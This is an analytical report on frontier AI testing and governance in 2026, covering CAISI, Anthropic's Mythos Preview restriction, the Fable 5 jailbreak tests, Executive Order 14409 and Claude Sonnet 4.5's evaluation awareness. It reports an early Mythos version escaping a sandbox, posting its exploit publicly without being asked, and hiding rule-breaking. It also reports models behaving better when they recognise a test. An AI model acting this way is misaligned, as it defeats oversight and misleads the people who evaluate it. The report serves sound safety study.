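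In October 2026 Scale AI, a CAISI partner, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially harmful usually answered it anyway. Scale and the government had announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before this first benchmark appeared, and the models it was meant to measure improved considerably in that time.

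### The halt to public reports in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The order set up a separate, classified testing process with a central role for the National Security Agency. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its sources expected CAISI to continue testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report.

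The White House gave no official reason for a pause. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. In the statement Gizmodo quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should help test models but asked the administration to let CAISI continue and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses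 about security flaws in Chinese models.

Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker. Publishing a model's overall score on a hacking benchmark seems much less dangerous, and companies already publish such scores. Ending publication entirely would also leave the public dependent on the companies' own accounts of their models.

Public reports resumed within about six weeks, covering GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST has since added an assessment of GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It has also released a draft on measuring how much models help people attempting harmful tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. No one seems to have announced that the June instruction had ended, so its status is unclear. The administration has remained secretive about its wider testing plans. It completed a voluntary framework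 for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

The public probably lost less information about American models than about Chinese ones because of the halt, since CAISI was already publishing little about American models. The assessments of individual models that NIST has listed since September 2025 cover models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. American models appear in them mainly for comparison. For example, a July report about GLM-5.2 published Mythos Preview's hacking scores. Some bills in Congress would give CAISI legal powers over developers, but for now it relies on companies for early access and on the administration for permission to publish.

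## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer restricts a model after its own tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not put the model on general sale. No law or official required this. The decision is the strongest example so far of the voluntary restraint by developers that advisory testing depends on.

### What the tests showed

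Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the model soon proved too good at hacking for the company's usual tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its public report on the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in each of ten attempts. In CyberGym, a harder test, a model gets a short description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

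A test on version 147 of the Firefox browser showed a much bigger difference. Besides finding a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control, and earlier models were poor at writing exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and asked it to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The company ran five trials per group, or 250 in all. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits, which is about 72% if the count covers the same 250 trials. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

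The 181 successes overstate the model's range. Nearly all of them used the same two bugs, and Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain an attack. When the testers removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four different bugs in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Another weakness of tests built on known flaws is that a model may have memorized the answers during training. Anthropic's researchers therefore had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws in real software. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies that each focused on a different file. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that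 let an attacker crash machines remotely. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, at a total cost of less than $20,000.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a remote computer, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote rather than an uplift study, but it suggests that attackers may no longer need much expertise.

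### The restriction and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that would use it to secure software. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to combine its exploits into complete attacks had concerned them most.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Under that policy, the company had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The policy did not list hacking among the risks. Anthropic therefore made its most cautious release decision outside the system of thresholds it had built for such decisions. The decision reflects well on the people who made it, but it is weak evidence that thresholds work.

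Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that replaced a general release. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored the partners for misuse but did not block dangerous requests, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Safety therefore depended heavily on which organisations Anthropic admitted.

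The plan was to give defenders a head start before other models with similar abilities became widely available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) put that head start at six to twelve months. By then, the company's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Repairs were much slower. As of April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself had found, and in June the company still described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. Finding a flaw makes users safer only once someone fixes it and they install the update.

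### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and confirmed much of what Anthropic had reported. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

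As with Kimi K3, the result did not show whether the model could succeed against a well-defended network. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of a network controlling industrial equipment, which was closer to an attack on critical infrastructure. About a month later, in May, the institute tested a newer version that completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network in six, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

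Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the comparisons that had made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

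Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

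The uncertainty about finding flaws does little to weaken the case for restricting the model. Attackers already have many known, unpatched flaws to choose from, and a model that reliably turns them into working attacks is dangerous even if it finds no new ones. Epoch AI itself concluded that if these abilities were widely released, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

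### Fable 5 and the return to general release

The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It said at launch that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now strong enough.

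These two statements are hard to reconcile, but part of the explanation may be that Anthropic settled for less precision. On 2 June it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. It admitted that the ones it launched a week later blocked many harmless requests. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse, flagged requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answered instead, and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Project Glasswing's partners got the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

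The evidence for the release came mostly from attempts to break these safeguards. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses. They found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks and no universal one.

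Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI came closer, making progress towards a universal jailbreak during a "brief initial testing window", but it released the model anyway. An authority with the power to block release could have insisted on more time to see whether the institute would succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which seems a fair reading of these tests. But 1,000 hours of attempts before launch is little compared with the time criminals could put in once the model was on sale.

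The first public challenge came within days, when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the researchers' method had not exposed any hacking ability unique to this class of model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms. It later reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1.

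Anthropic also had a commercial reason to move quickly. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic both judged the safeguards ready and would earn the revenue, though this doesn't show that money drove the decision.

### Would restraint work for other dangers?

Several things made it easier for Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. Researchers could measure the danger, because an exploit either works or fails and they can run one on their own computers without hurting anybody. Defenders gained from early access, so the company could restrict the model and still put it to good use. Anthropic also kept selling its other models and planned to charge Project Glasswing's partners once their credits ran out.

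Biological risk is much harder to measure. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic had chosen as the sign of a notable ability. The groups were small, and someone with a perfect protocol would still have much to do to produce a virus. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, but it applied strong protections anyway.

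A head start would also help less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than patching a program. The commercial condition is easier to meet. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and Anthropic can still sell Fable 5 for everything else. A developer can therefore afford to be cautious about biology, but it may not know when it needs to be.

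The conditions are mostly not met for loss of control. In one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. In rare cases, early versions also broke rules and tried to hide it. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let its staff use them, despite a 24-hour review beforehand. Its automated tests did not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers where this behaviour occurred.

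Restricting customers' access would not have prevented any of this, because it happened inside the company. For an equivalent restraint, Anthropic would have to stop its own researchers from using its best model, which would slow the work the company depends on. Outside safety researchers might learn a lot from early access to a model that resists control, but they have no ready fix to apply.

### The pause commitments Anthropic dropped

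Anthropic held back a finished product but did not stop developing more capable ones, and it released Mythos 5 two months later. In February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had already dropped its commitments to pause, regardless of what its competitors did, if its protections were not ready. The new policy still has capability thresholds, but it no longer ties each one to a fixed level of protection, and it relies more on regular public reports about overall risk.

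Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Mythos Preview system card called it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. In June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

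But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Dropping the promise also removed a standard that outsiders could hold Anthropic to. The restriction of Mythos Preview shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales without having promised to, but it can reverse a voluntary decision like this at any time.

Project Glasswing is no substitute for a pause, because it only controlled who could use a model that Anthropic had already built. Anthropic's point about competitors is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 was only about four months behind Mythos Preview relative to the trend, according to Epoch AI's figures, so another developer would probably have reached similar hacking ability within the year if Anthropic alone had paused in February. A delay of a few months would still have helped the people patching software, who had fixed very few of the flaws by April.

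## Executive Order 14409 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic decided on its own to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026, but by late June the US government was taking part in such decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to models with exceptional hacking ability. Over the next four weeks the government forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law on approving models, and the order gave the government no power to block them.

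### The text of the order

An executive order lets the president direct federal agencies, but it generally cannot impose new duties on companies without a statute behind it. Most of this order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against hacking. Agencies must protect their own networks and set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and patch software flaws. They must also help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

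Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark, which is a set of secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and to choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, decides which models qualify. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.

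Section 3(b) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use the framework to find out whether a model still in development was covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before a public release. If the scheme had existed in the spring and Anthropic had taken part, the government could have had Mythos Preview a month before Apple and Microsoft did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft, which the White House scrapped in May, set the period at 90 days, and industry leaders had reportedly pushed for 14, according to The Record.

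Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves their authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department can still restrict a model under export law.

The order barely addresses what should happen after a worrying result. It sets no level of danger at which a release should be delayed, and it requires no extra safeguards for a covered model. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order does make findings more likely to reach senior officials, because it involves the NSA and the White House from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress,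 warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

### The request to OpenAI

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreigners from using the models. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to sort its users by nationality. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, which both the company and the administration considered roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

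The government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other by the president's science adviser. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials were concerned that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to exploit software flaws, according to DW.

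Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The preview began on 26 June. It included about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

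OpenAI's public statement was milder than Altman's message to staff. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part, which is different from asking it to approve each one. It is unclear whether officials rejected anyone, which would be the best evidence of how much control they had. OpenAI also objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. It had agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

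OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It wrote that benchmarks could not capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But Altman posted on the same day that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" until the government intervened, so the company had apparently not considered the uncertainty a reason to wait.

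### The "green light"

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch that night and released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed this account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official also overstated section 3(c) of the June order by saying that the order bars mandatory licensing.

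The two accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI did not need legal permission and could have launched on 26 June as planned, but it waited and announced the launch on the day officials were reportedly satisfied. For OpenAI's customers, the effect was much like that of a short licensing process.

It is much harder to tell whether the delay made anyone safer. Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published what CAISI found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. If CAISI found weaknesses that OpenAI fixed, the release would be a good example of testing that prevented harm. If CAISI found nothing, the main benefit was a 13-day head start for about 20 organisations, which is a short time to patch software. The government had asked for the restriction before CAISI finished its tests, so it was acting on the model's general ability rather than a particular finding.

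The episode was largely improvised. The classified benchmark and the framework were not due until 1 August, and the order does not mention the government approving customers one at a time.

### Who may use a new model

In July it seemed that the customer approvals might become permanent. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI, would now need government approval through a new programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

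It is uncertain whether the approval requirement was already in force. Constantin described it as in force, while Quartz (2026), drawing on the same CNBC report, wrote that Gold Eagle "would create" a central body with authority over access. The order had provided for developers and the government to choose trusted partners together, but CNBC's sources described something closer to a government veto.

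There is a reasonable case for involving the government. Project Glasswing depended on admitting the right organisations, and officials may know better than Anthropic which utilities are most exposed or which companies a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated. But early access to the best models is valuable, and there are no public criteria for getting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes a hypothetical government that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access before an election and denies it to the other's. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if this happened.

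### Astra and other later releases

Developers continued to show the government their models. On 21 July Google said it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The most important case was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September as its first model with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

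The administration reviewed Astra before its release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process", noted that it was voluntary, and said, "But we of course did it." OpenAI first gave the model to organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would get it "in the coming days", but that its strongest hacking abilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers.

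Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's measure, yet the planned gap between its release to the first partners and its release to ordinary customers was shorter. One likely reason is that the government had already finished its review when the partners got the model, as the order intends. OpenAI's restrictions on the hacking features may also have reassured officials. The review's results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government asked for those restrictions or OpenAI chose them.

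Anthropic also followed officials' wishes that September by keeping Mythos 5.1 from British testers. Much less is known about Google's most capable models. No public account seems to establish whether the government reviewed Gemini 4 before Google released it in the autumn, or whether officials had any say in who got it first.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them the White House would not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the lack of incident reporting, the companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work from memory.

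Most public information comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about these meetings. The fullest account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. A covered model must be closed (its developer has not published the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One of Axios' sources later described the definition as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean". It is also unclear how this definition relates to the NSA's classified threshold, which was supposed to determine which models are covered.

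During the review, the developer or the government must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework also limits employees' access, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took to mean access by the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to 30 days, which few other rules do. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then a developer's staff may have been using the model for months, as Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement.

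Several offices share the review. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House would not immediately explain which measures the tests used or how officials would report the results. The framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release.

Only part of this secrecy comes from the order. It classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the framework itself is not classified. When Axios raised this point, an official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). According to Semafor, officials had also told companies that they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

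In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House to ask it to publish the framework. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that there were still no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

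### What a refusal would cost

The scheme is legally voluntary, since no statute requires a developer to submit a model under the order and the order contains no penalty for refusing. Critics from both sides of American politics argue that it is compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress described the scheme as voluntary "in name only" and the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

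The timing supports them. OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked less than two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress goes further and accuses the administration of punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. The evidence for this is weaker, at least on testing. The government acted against Anthropic after learning that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused to submit the model for testing. But other developers could see that the government could shut down a major product in an afternoon, and would have to consider this before refusing a request.

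A shutdown would be especially expensive for a company about to sell shares to the public. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at more than $900 billion, was one of several large AI companies planning to go public. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", since investors may pay less for a company if officials can delay its best product.

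Officials can also use government contracts to pressure AI developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the administration planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge called the label "Orwellian" and that two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The dispute showed that the administration was willing to use its purchasing power against an AI developer that refused a request, though the request did not concern testing.

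Companies may also cooperate with testing to win political favour. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Developers need officials' goodwill on many other matters, and cooperating on testing is a fairly easy way to earn it.

The threat of legislation is probably a weaker pressure. In early May the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review, which gives a company that opposes one a reason to make the voluntary version work. But Anthropic has asked for binding rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he testified in 2023. Both companies have less to fear from a law than from unpredictable decisions by the White House.

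Some of the cooperation is surely genuine. OpenAI had an interest in learning about weaknesses in Astra before criminals did, and Altman said that work with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improved. No developer is known to have refused a review under the order, so we have no direct evidence of what would happen if one did. But for a large American company with closed models, government customers and nervous investors, refusing looks risky enough to make the scheme close to compulsory.

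Informal pressure works best on the companies that already had testing agreements with CAISI, and adds little for other developers, where advisory testing was weakest. The framework leaves out open-weight models, and its text reportedly rules out using it to restrict them after release. Chinese developers have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," Axios' source said.

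### Pressure as a substitute for law

Informal pressure can lead to action against a developer's wishes, which advisory testing usually does not. It led to a restricted release of GPT-5.6 within days, without a bill or a court case. A statute that required formal findings and hearings would almost certainly have been slower.

However, nobody outside the talks can check whether officials used the pressure well. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no appeals procedure. Officials could use the same methods to help a favoured company or punish a critic, and they could also lose interest in a real danger. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the policy volatile after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

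The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Such a power would be easier to challenge than a phone call from the White House, and it would apply even to a company that did not care about the president's goodwill.

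### Objections to the scheme's design

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Adding an assessor would take time, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days, but the assessor could examine the benchmark before any model is submitted. Outside assessment is also desirable because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

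Smaller companies complain that secret rules favour large ones. They were mostly absent from the August meeting, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Nolan found that some open-weight developers also worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Their exclusion could also help them, because they avoid the delay. Many small companies have no model near the frontier and would not be covered. The complaint is strongest for a company that is catching up and needs to know months ahead whether its next model will be covered.

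The best argument for secrecy is that it protects the tests. A developer that knew the benchmark's tasks could train a model to score below the threshold. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in June that companies might try to "game" benchmarks to avoid regulation. Foreign governments could also learn from published tasks which weaknesses worry the NSA. These risks justify hiding the tasks and probably the exact threshold, but not who conducts the review, how a company can contest a decision, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner.

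Supporters can also point to speed and flexibility. Officials wrote the framework in two months, while Congress had still not passed a comparable law three years after Altman's testimony. The NSA can also raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without new legislation. But Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that while he supports clear regulation, "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

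The order's most serious limitation for catastrophic risk is that its benchmark measures only hacking. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI placed all three versions of GPT-5.6 in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk as well as for cybersecurity. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could stay below the NSA's threshold, and the government would then have no reason under the order to ask for it. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, and the unpublished framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader than the order. Starting with hacking is defensible, since it was the most urgent danger in June 2026 and the easiest to measure. But six months after the order, officials have not announced an equivalent benchmark for biological weapons or loss of control.

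## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the limits of what tests can detect

A test can miss a danger whether a developer invites the test, the White House asks for it or a statute requires it. A model may behave better in tests than in real use. Testers may run out of time or computing power before they find everything the model can do, and a failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not turn up in a few thousand trials.

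Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, became hard to ignore in September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. During safety tests, this model's responses often included remarks that someone seemed to be testing it.

### How often Sonnet 4.5 spotted a test

Anthropic did much of its early testing for harmful tendencies with an automated auditor, another Claude model that played users or whole companies in scenarios based on about 400 short ideas. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 questioned the situation, or refused to go along with it, in about 13% of the resulting transcripts. Some scenarios were clumsy. In one, the auditor played a user who kept stating a strong political opinion and then dropping it as soon as the model disagreed. Sonnet 4.5 replied, "This isn't how people actually change their minds," and added that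 it thought the user was testing it.

Anthropic then added a filter that rejected the auditor's least realistic messages before Sonnet 4.5 received them. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. This small increase suggests that the model had behaved slightly better when the tests were easier to recognise.

UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, also examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In UK AISI's scenarios, the model commented on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two groups used different scenarios, so their percentages are not comparable, but both found a large increase over earlier models.

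When UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, the model did no better than its predecessors. It had apparently become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them. This also casts doubt on older results, because earlier models may have recognised tests without saying so.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not use strategic deception in any of Apollo's tasks, while the comparison models did so in up to 12% of cases. But in at least some tasks, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its written reasoning showed that it had recognised it was being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the good result.

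### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Anthropic's researchers could go beyond the outside testers' reports because they could look inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find patterns in those numbers that correspond roughly to concepts. Anthropic chose 14 patterns related to fiction, fakery or testing. It found some of them by comparing the model's numbers for pairs of sentences, such as one saying that a scenario was fictional and another saying that it was real.

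The researchers then suppressed each pattern while the model worked through 100 honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to do something wrong. Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the patterns made it mention this less often. Suppressing some of them also led the model to misbehave, in 8–9% of the honeypots at worst and in 5% or fewer for most patterns. As a control, the researchers disturbed ten randomly chosen patterns, which caused no misbehaviour.

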